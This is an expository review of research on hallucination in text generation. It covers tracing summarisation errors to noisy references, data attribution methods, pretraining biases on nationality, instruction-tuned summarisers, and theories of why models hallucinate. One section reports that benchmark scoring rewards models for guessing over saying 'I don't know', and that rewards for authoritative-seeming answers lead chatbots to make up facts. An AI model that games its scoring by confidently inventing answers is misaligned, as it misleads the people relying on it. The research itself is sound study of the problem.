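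Some of those were still noisy. Ladhak and colleagues print two references that CEA ranked as suspect but spaCy counted as clean: "Joanne Starkey reviews Villa Doria restaurant in Bellmore, Long Island" and a similar one in which Jon Pareles reviews a concert by Devo. SpaCy missed them because it didn't recognise the reviewers' names as people. Neither name appears in the text of its article, though both are probably correct.

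Like the headlines that add a weekday, such references train a model to guess. For a review of the play *Snakebit*, the human summary named Peter Marks as the critic, the ordinary model's summary named Ben Brantley, and the oracle's named Stephen Holden. The model trained on CEA's cleaned data produced "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play Snakebit", with no critic named. This summary is more faithful, but a reader might prefer to know the critic. Adding each article's byline to the source would make these references faithful without deleting any.

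The other real test used the E2E restaurant descriptions and only five edited errors. One description put a riverside coffee shop in the city centre, and another left out that a coffee shop was family-friendly. CEA reduced the semantic error rate from 6.08 to 2.76 and raised BLEU from 33.81 to 35.19. The error rate was 5.08 with TracIn and 1.43 with the oracle, which removed every example that Dušek and colleagues' hand-written rules would have corrected. A random ranking scored 50.49 for detection, so about half of the training set was noisy by those rules. CEA scored 71.60 and removed as many examples as the oracle, about half of the data.

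### Missing controls

Deleting so much data could change a model's error rate regardless of which examples are removed, but neither experiment retrained a model after random removal as a control. On the news data, TracIn serves as a partial control because its ranking was barely better than chance. Removing its top 50,000 examples left the hallucination rate at 17.86%, so a smaller training set does not by itself explain CEA's result. The model retrained after TracIn's removals also had a lower ROUGE-L than CEA's, which suggests that much of CEA's drop in ROUGE-L came from having less data.

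A later study supports using the random control. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting those examples had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better than deleting the examples, and better than rewriting the answers in random ones.

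They found a similar pattern with refusals of harmful requests. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the examples with the most harmful estimated influence gave 0.784, and deleting random examples gave 0.763. Rewriting the answers in the most harmful examples as refusals gave 0.831, compared with 0.880 when the most helpful examples were rewritten and 0.795 when random ones were.

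CEA removed a far larger share of the data than loss truncation and targeted a narrower error, so these results do not contradict those for loss truncation. But they suggest editing suspect references instead of deleting them. Cutting "Joanne Starkey" from a reference would keep an otherwise useful summary of a restaurant review.

The retraining experiments also leave out loss truncation, although Hashimoto helped develop both methods. The comparison would be especially interesting on the news data, where a regular critic's name may be about as easy to predict as a weekday. If so, truncation would tend to keep the references that CEA removes. Ladhak and colleagues also didn't control for extractiveness, although they had when testing loss truncation, so some of the improvement may come from extra copying.

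CEA assumes that a model's errors come from noise in its training data, so Ladhak and colleagues expect it to be less useful where the data are clean and carefully curated. Some errors may instead come from spurious patterns the model has learned, and they say it is unclear whether removing examples would help with those. The same doubt applies to errors inherited from pretraining.

### Larger models and later attribution methods

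CEA lost most of its advantage when other researchers tried it on larger models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted the same four swaps and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on them. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a planted error ranks above an ordinary example, which is 50% for random guessing. CEA had scored between 97.8% and 99.7% on BART, but on the larger models it scored between 57% and 72%, below BM25 in all twelve combinations of model and swap.

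Wu and colleagues' own method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), scored between 82% and 94%. It uses the contrast from CEA, which they cite as the source, and adds two corrections. It subtracts the influence scores computed on the model before fine-tuning, because a model trained on text about England and China already has associations that did not come from the fine-tuning data. It also averages the scores over several stages of training. For the England–China swap on LLaMA 2, AUC was 93.5% with both corrections, 84.8% without the averaging and 67.9% without the subtraction. These figures measure only detection, and Wu and colleagues did not retrain the models on cleaned data.

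The contrast helps more with some kinds of output than others. Sindlinger and colleagues, who also take it from CEA, trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern or state a given fact, then tested whether influence methods could find those sentences. The contrast was essential for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself") and for words like "anymore" that need a negative. It added little for two other grammatical patterns and for facts.

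Facts were hard to trace even with contrastive error attribution. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences found by one of the influence methods mentioned only one part. These results suggest that tracing invented facts back to pretraining data may be hard, though the models were small.

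Yu, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but with fifty it found fewer than 10%. BM25 did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive names.

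The trouble is that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and log loss gives them little weight once the model has learned them. If p is the probability of a token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)]).

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log loss is a hundredth of the gradient of the negative log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. CEA's score depends on the same log-loss gradients, at least for small steps. That may be one reason it worked best from an early copy of the model, which had not yet learned the planted errors as thoroughly.

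Other methods resemble CEA but do not derive from it. DABGO, from *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), takes ten gradient steps towards a generated text and, separately, ten steps away from it. It then ranks training examples by the absolute difference in loss between the two resulting models. Berdoz and colleagues do not cite CEA. They credit work on unlearning, including *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024). Isonuma and Titov made a model unlearn a set of test texts and measured how much its loss rose on each training dataset.

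DABGO is easier to use because it needs no corrected output, but it looks for training examples that influenced the whole text rather than the error in it. For a sentence describing ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", it found a Wikipedia passage with the same phrase. Berdoz and colleagues tested it by removing up to 100 top-ranked passages and retraining a small model. For the four generated texts they tried, the loss rose more than it did after removing passages picked by BM25 or two other methods.

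CEA also needs an error that a small edit can fix, and a broad fault such as flattery is harder to fix that way. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the example output with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the trait, and estimate how each training example affects it. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. Removing the examples ranked highest by this measure reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. A much simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was about twenty times faster and often did nearly as well.

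These methods can rank the same training examples very differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of them on 35 fine-tuned models. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text similarity. Even when a method only had to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, its accuracy was consistently above 75% only if both methods belonged to the same family.

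## Hallucinations that cleaner references do not remove

Some of the evidence that noisy references are only part of the problem comes from Hashimoto's own work. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus, Hashimoto and colleagues linked one kind of error to pretraining, when a model learns from general text before being fine-tuned on summaries.

### Names that override the article

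The study uses the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality. Ladhak and colleagues replaced the person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. One paragraph describes Antoine Richard as a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. When they changed the name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART fine-tuned on XSum wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although the paragraph mentions neither Japan nor his parents.

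A summary counted as a hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table shows how often models fine-tuned on XSum did this, by the region the new name came from. PEGASUS is another pretrained summariser. The last column gives the average length of the passages each model copied from the article.

| Model | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Copied passage (tokens) |
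|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters trained | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% | 2.05 |
| BART, adapter | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% | 1.72 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% | 4.67 |
| PEGASUS | 0.62% | 1.37% | 4.57% | 1.60% | 8.53 |

Hallucinations also depended on the rest of the biography. BART labelled people with French names as French in 51% of Japanese biographies but in only 5% of American ones. Names from outside Wikipedia gave similar results, with rates of 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese names, against 4% for German and 2% for French ones, so memorised Wikipedia pages don't explain the pattern.

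To measure what the models had learned before fine-tuning, Ladhak and colleagues had them complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. BART picked the right country for 71.20% of Asian names and 14.33% of names from the Americas. Across the 15 countries in the study, the more accurately BART matched names to a country, the more often its summaries hallucinated that nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

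They then fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail and on New York Times summaries, which are less noisy than XSum. The hallucination rate dropped to single digits for every country, but the correlations were 0.91 and 0.94. Cleaner references made the error rarer without changing which names triggered it. Models trained on these datasets also copy more, which may explain part of the drop.

The higher correlations do not mean that pretraining matters more when the references are cleaner. A rank correlation ignores how large the rates are, and with 15 countries, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 is roughly 0.5 to 0.93. The correlations also cannot establish cause, because nobody changed the pretraining data. Ladhak and colleagues also leave open where the associations come from. Some names may be easier to recognise from their spelling, and a language like Swahili does not point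 to one nationality because it is spoken in several countries.

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that learns the task while the original network stays fixed. With the same noisy XSum references, it cut the overall rate from 12.87% to 6.71%, and the model copied slightly less. So the references alone do not determine how much a model hallucinates. Pretraining also seems unlikely to be the whole cause, because the adapter version is closer to the pretrained model yet makes fewer of these errors. Perhaps a model learns from XSum's references to add background about people, and draws that background from pretraining. That would explain why cleaner data lowered the rates but left the pattern intact, though the study does not test it.

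### Summaries without reference examples

If references teach a model to add information that is not in the article, one remedy is to stop training on them, and by 2022 some large models could summarise an article from an instruction alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), which Hashimoto also co-authored, compared ten models of that period. Three annotators judged whether each summary was faithful, using 100 articles from each of two datasets.

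The table gives the share of faithful summaries with no examples and with five reference summaries in the prompt. The Instruct models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples | CNN/DailyMail, no examples | CNN/DailyMail, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
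| Instruct Ada | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On XSum, a fine-tuned PEGASUS scored 0.57 for faithfulness and the references scored 0.37. Only one system, the smallest GPT-3 model prompted without examples, was less faithful than the references. On CNN/DailyMail, the references scored 0.84 and PEGASUS scored 0.97, about as faithful as the best instruction-tuned models.

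This is good evidence that bad references cause hallucination. Five XSum references lowered Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score from 0.97 to 0.77 without any change to the model's parameters. They also raised its coherence score from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, so the model picked up the references' style as well as the practice of adding facts. The researchers tested a single set of five articles, which they chose by hand because some XSum articles were unreadable, but all four models in the table became less faithful with them.

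The same result makes loss truncation and CEA less necessary for summarisation. A developer who can get 0.97 from an instruction has little reason to fine-tune on XSum and then correct the hallucinations that result. But instruction tuning still uses examples or ratings from people, which can also be noisy. Copying may also have contributed to the score, as it did with loss truncation. Instruct Davinci's summaries were much more extractive than those of the freelance writers Zhang and colleagues hired for comparison. Zhang and colleagues considered it an open question whether fine-tuning on good references would do even better.

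Noisy references also distort the scoring. Systems with higher ROUGE-L tended to be more faithful on CNN/DailyMail (rank correlation 0.54) but less faithful on XSum (−0.27). A model whose ROUGE on XSum drops after its training data is cleaned has therefore not necessarily become worse.

### Errors from accurate training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if its pretraining text contained none. The argument goes as follows:

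1. Assume that every statement in the training data is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones.
2. Any language model can double as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on an equal mix of training statements and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

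   2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

3. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model and the data give to the statements above the threshold. Training on log loss keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.
4. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a stranger's name reveals a birthday, so no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones unless the date was in the training data.
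5. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often the model will face facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate for unseen events in general.

With N training examples, the result for birthdays is that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is weaker. With δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. It also doesn't imply that the model will get the facts that appeared once wrong, since it may memorise those and fail on the ones it never saw.

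A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its log loss would be very high. The bound applies to models that fit their data well, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable for every system. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, reports related evidence that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare ones.

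The birthday argument applies to recall, where the answer has to come from the model's parameters, but a summariser is given the article. If the biography states that an athlete is French, no fact is missing, and the singleton rate does not affect whether the summariser calls him Japanese. The general inequality in step 2 also covers errors that contradict a prompt, but those errors come from a poor model rather than missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters.

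The Gigaword headline that ends in "Thursday" is a mixed case. The model has a source, but the day is as unpredictable from it as a birthday. Leaving out the day is equivalent to answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training data as a cause of hallucination, and expect them to push error rates above the bounds they derive. Their theory therefore implies a limit on how much cleaning the data can improve recall of facts, but it does not conflict with Hashimoto's account of headlines.

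Hashimoto later studied recall in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), which found that fine-tuning on true facts can make a model less accurate if the model stored those facts poorly in pretraining. Every fact in the paper's simulation had appeared in pretraining, unlike the unfamiliar facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning on the most popular facts still gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular.

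Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a shortcut. Asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person or offer a common occupation such as "actor". Training on weakly stored facts strengthens the shortcut. In a one-layer transformer, they prove that this training shifts attention from the person's name to the words that specify the type of question. The model still has the right answer in its parameters but no longer outputs it. It can still recall strongly stored facts after a larger shift.

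Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored 7% higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when fine-tuned on the better-known half of the data than when fine-tuned on the other half. They also scored 6% and 4% higher on two sets of questions about people, places and other entities. Fine-tuning on the better-known half alone worked as well as using the full dataset. No filter for false or unsupported statements would find the harmful half, because everything in it is true.

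### Rewards for guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterward because of how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

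They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose one point by answering. This part of the paper is an argument about incentives: they do not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guesses less. The incentive also remains when a model can search for information, because guessing still pays whenever the search fails.

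Hashimoto (2024) includes a similar explanation in *LLMs*, the slides for a summer-school lecture. According to a slide he borrowed from a Stanford course, rewarding chatbots for answers that seem authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are true, can lead them to make up facts. The cause here is the reward in later training, whereas his 2020 paper attributed hallucinations to the references.

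The same lecture presents a remedy that applies whatever the cause of the hallucination. The method produces less and less specific versions of an answer and scores the model's confidence in each. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to set a confidence cutoff so that, for example, 95% of the answers it returns are correct. This removes detail, so an answer to "Who is Michael Jordan?" may lose the claims that made it useful.

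### Tracing errors to pretraining text

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of actual errors. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine tasks and checked them automatically. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 3% of the statements in its news summaries to 86% on a set of yes-or-no questions that required a justification.

They then checked samples of the errors against pretraining text and sorted them by whether the text contained the correct fact (type A), a wrong fact or one taken out of context (type B), or neither (type C). For summaries, they instead checked whether the model had misstated something in the article or added something to it.

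| Task | Errors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | 25 to 73 invented packages per model | 38% to 72% appear in pretraining text (type B) |
| Naming senators' colleges | 500 | The correct college is often in the text (type A) |
| Describing meetings between people who never overlapped | 100 for each of three models | The two names rarely appear in the same document, so few are type B |
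| Summarising news | 100 | 83% misread the article, 17% add outside facts |
| Simplifying text | 49 with a checkable term | 65% of the terms appear in pretraining text |

The 72% figure represents 21 of the 29 packages that Llama-3-70B invented. Meta has not disclosed that model's training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, instead. For OLMo, the only one of the eight models with public training data, the figure was 28 of 73, or 38%.

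Few of these package names come from incorrect text. Some refer to files inside one programmer's own project, and others to packages that have since been retired or to parts of a larger package, so the names were correct where they appeared. Finding a name in the training text also doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Proving that would require removing the documents that contain the name and retraining the model, as Ladhak and colleagues did with CEA.

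The summarisation result is the most relevant to Hashimoto's two methods. In Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study of models fine-tuned on XSum, adding outside information was far more common than misreading the article. Among the more capable models in *HALOGEN*, which summarised CNN/DailyMail articles from an instruction, misreading was about five times as common as adding information. The datasets differ, so this comparison does not reliably measure progress. But loss truncation and CEA target errors that a model learns from its references, and neither has an obvious way to stop a model from confusing two people in an article.

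Weaker models still produce additions. OLMo 7B produced 11 of the 17 in the sample, and in a further check of 50 of its errors, 46% were additions. About 30% of those additions were dates or other information about time, like the weekday in the headline.

### How often recent models follow the wrong association

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search turned off. Each of the 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The models named the wrong scientist in 2.50% to 37.23% of answers, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The researchers designed this forced choice to be misleading, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the same models invent facts in ordinary use.

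Many of the wrong answers came from models that got the deciding fact right when asked about it separately. Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are frequent in pretraining. A description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still lead a model to answer "Einstein", because the theory and his name often appear together. Their theorem relies on the assumption that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidate answers. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the test results are stronger evidence than the theorem.

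The models made similar mistakes on 500 questions about everyday tasks, with error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.
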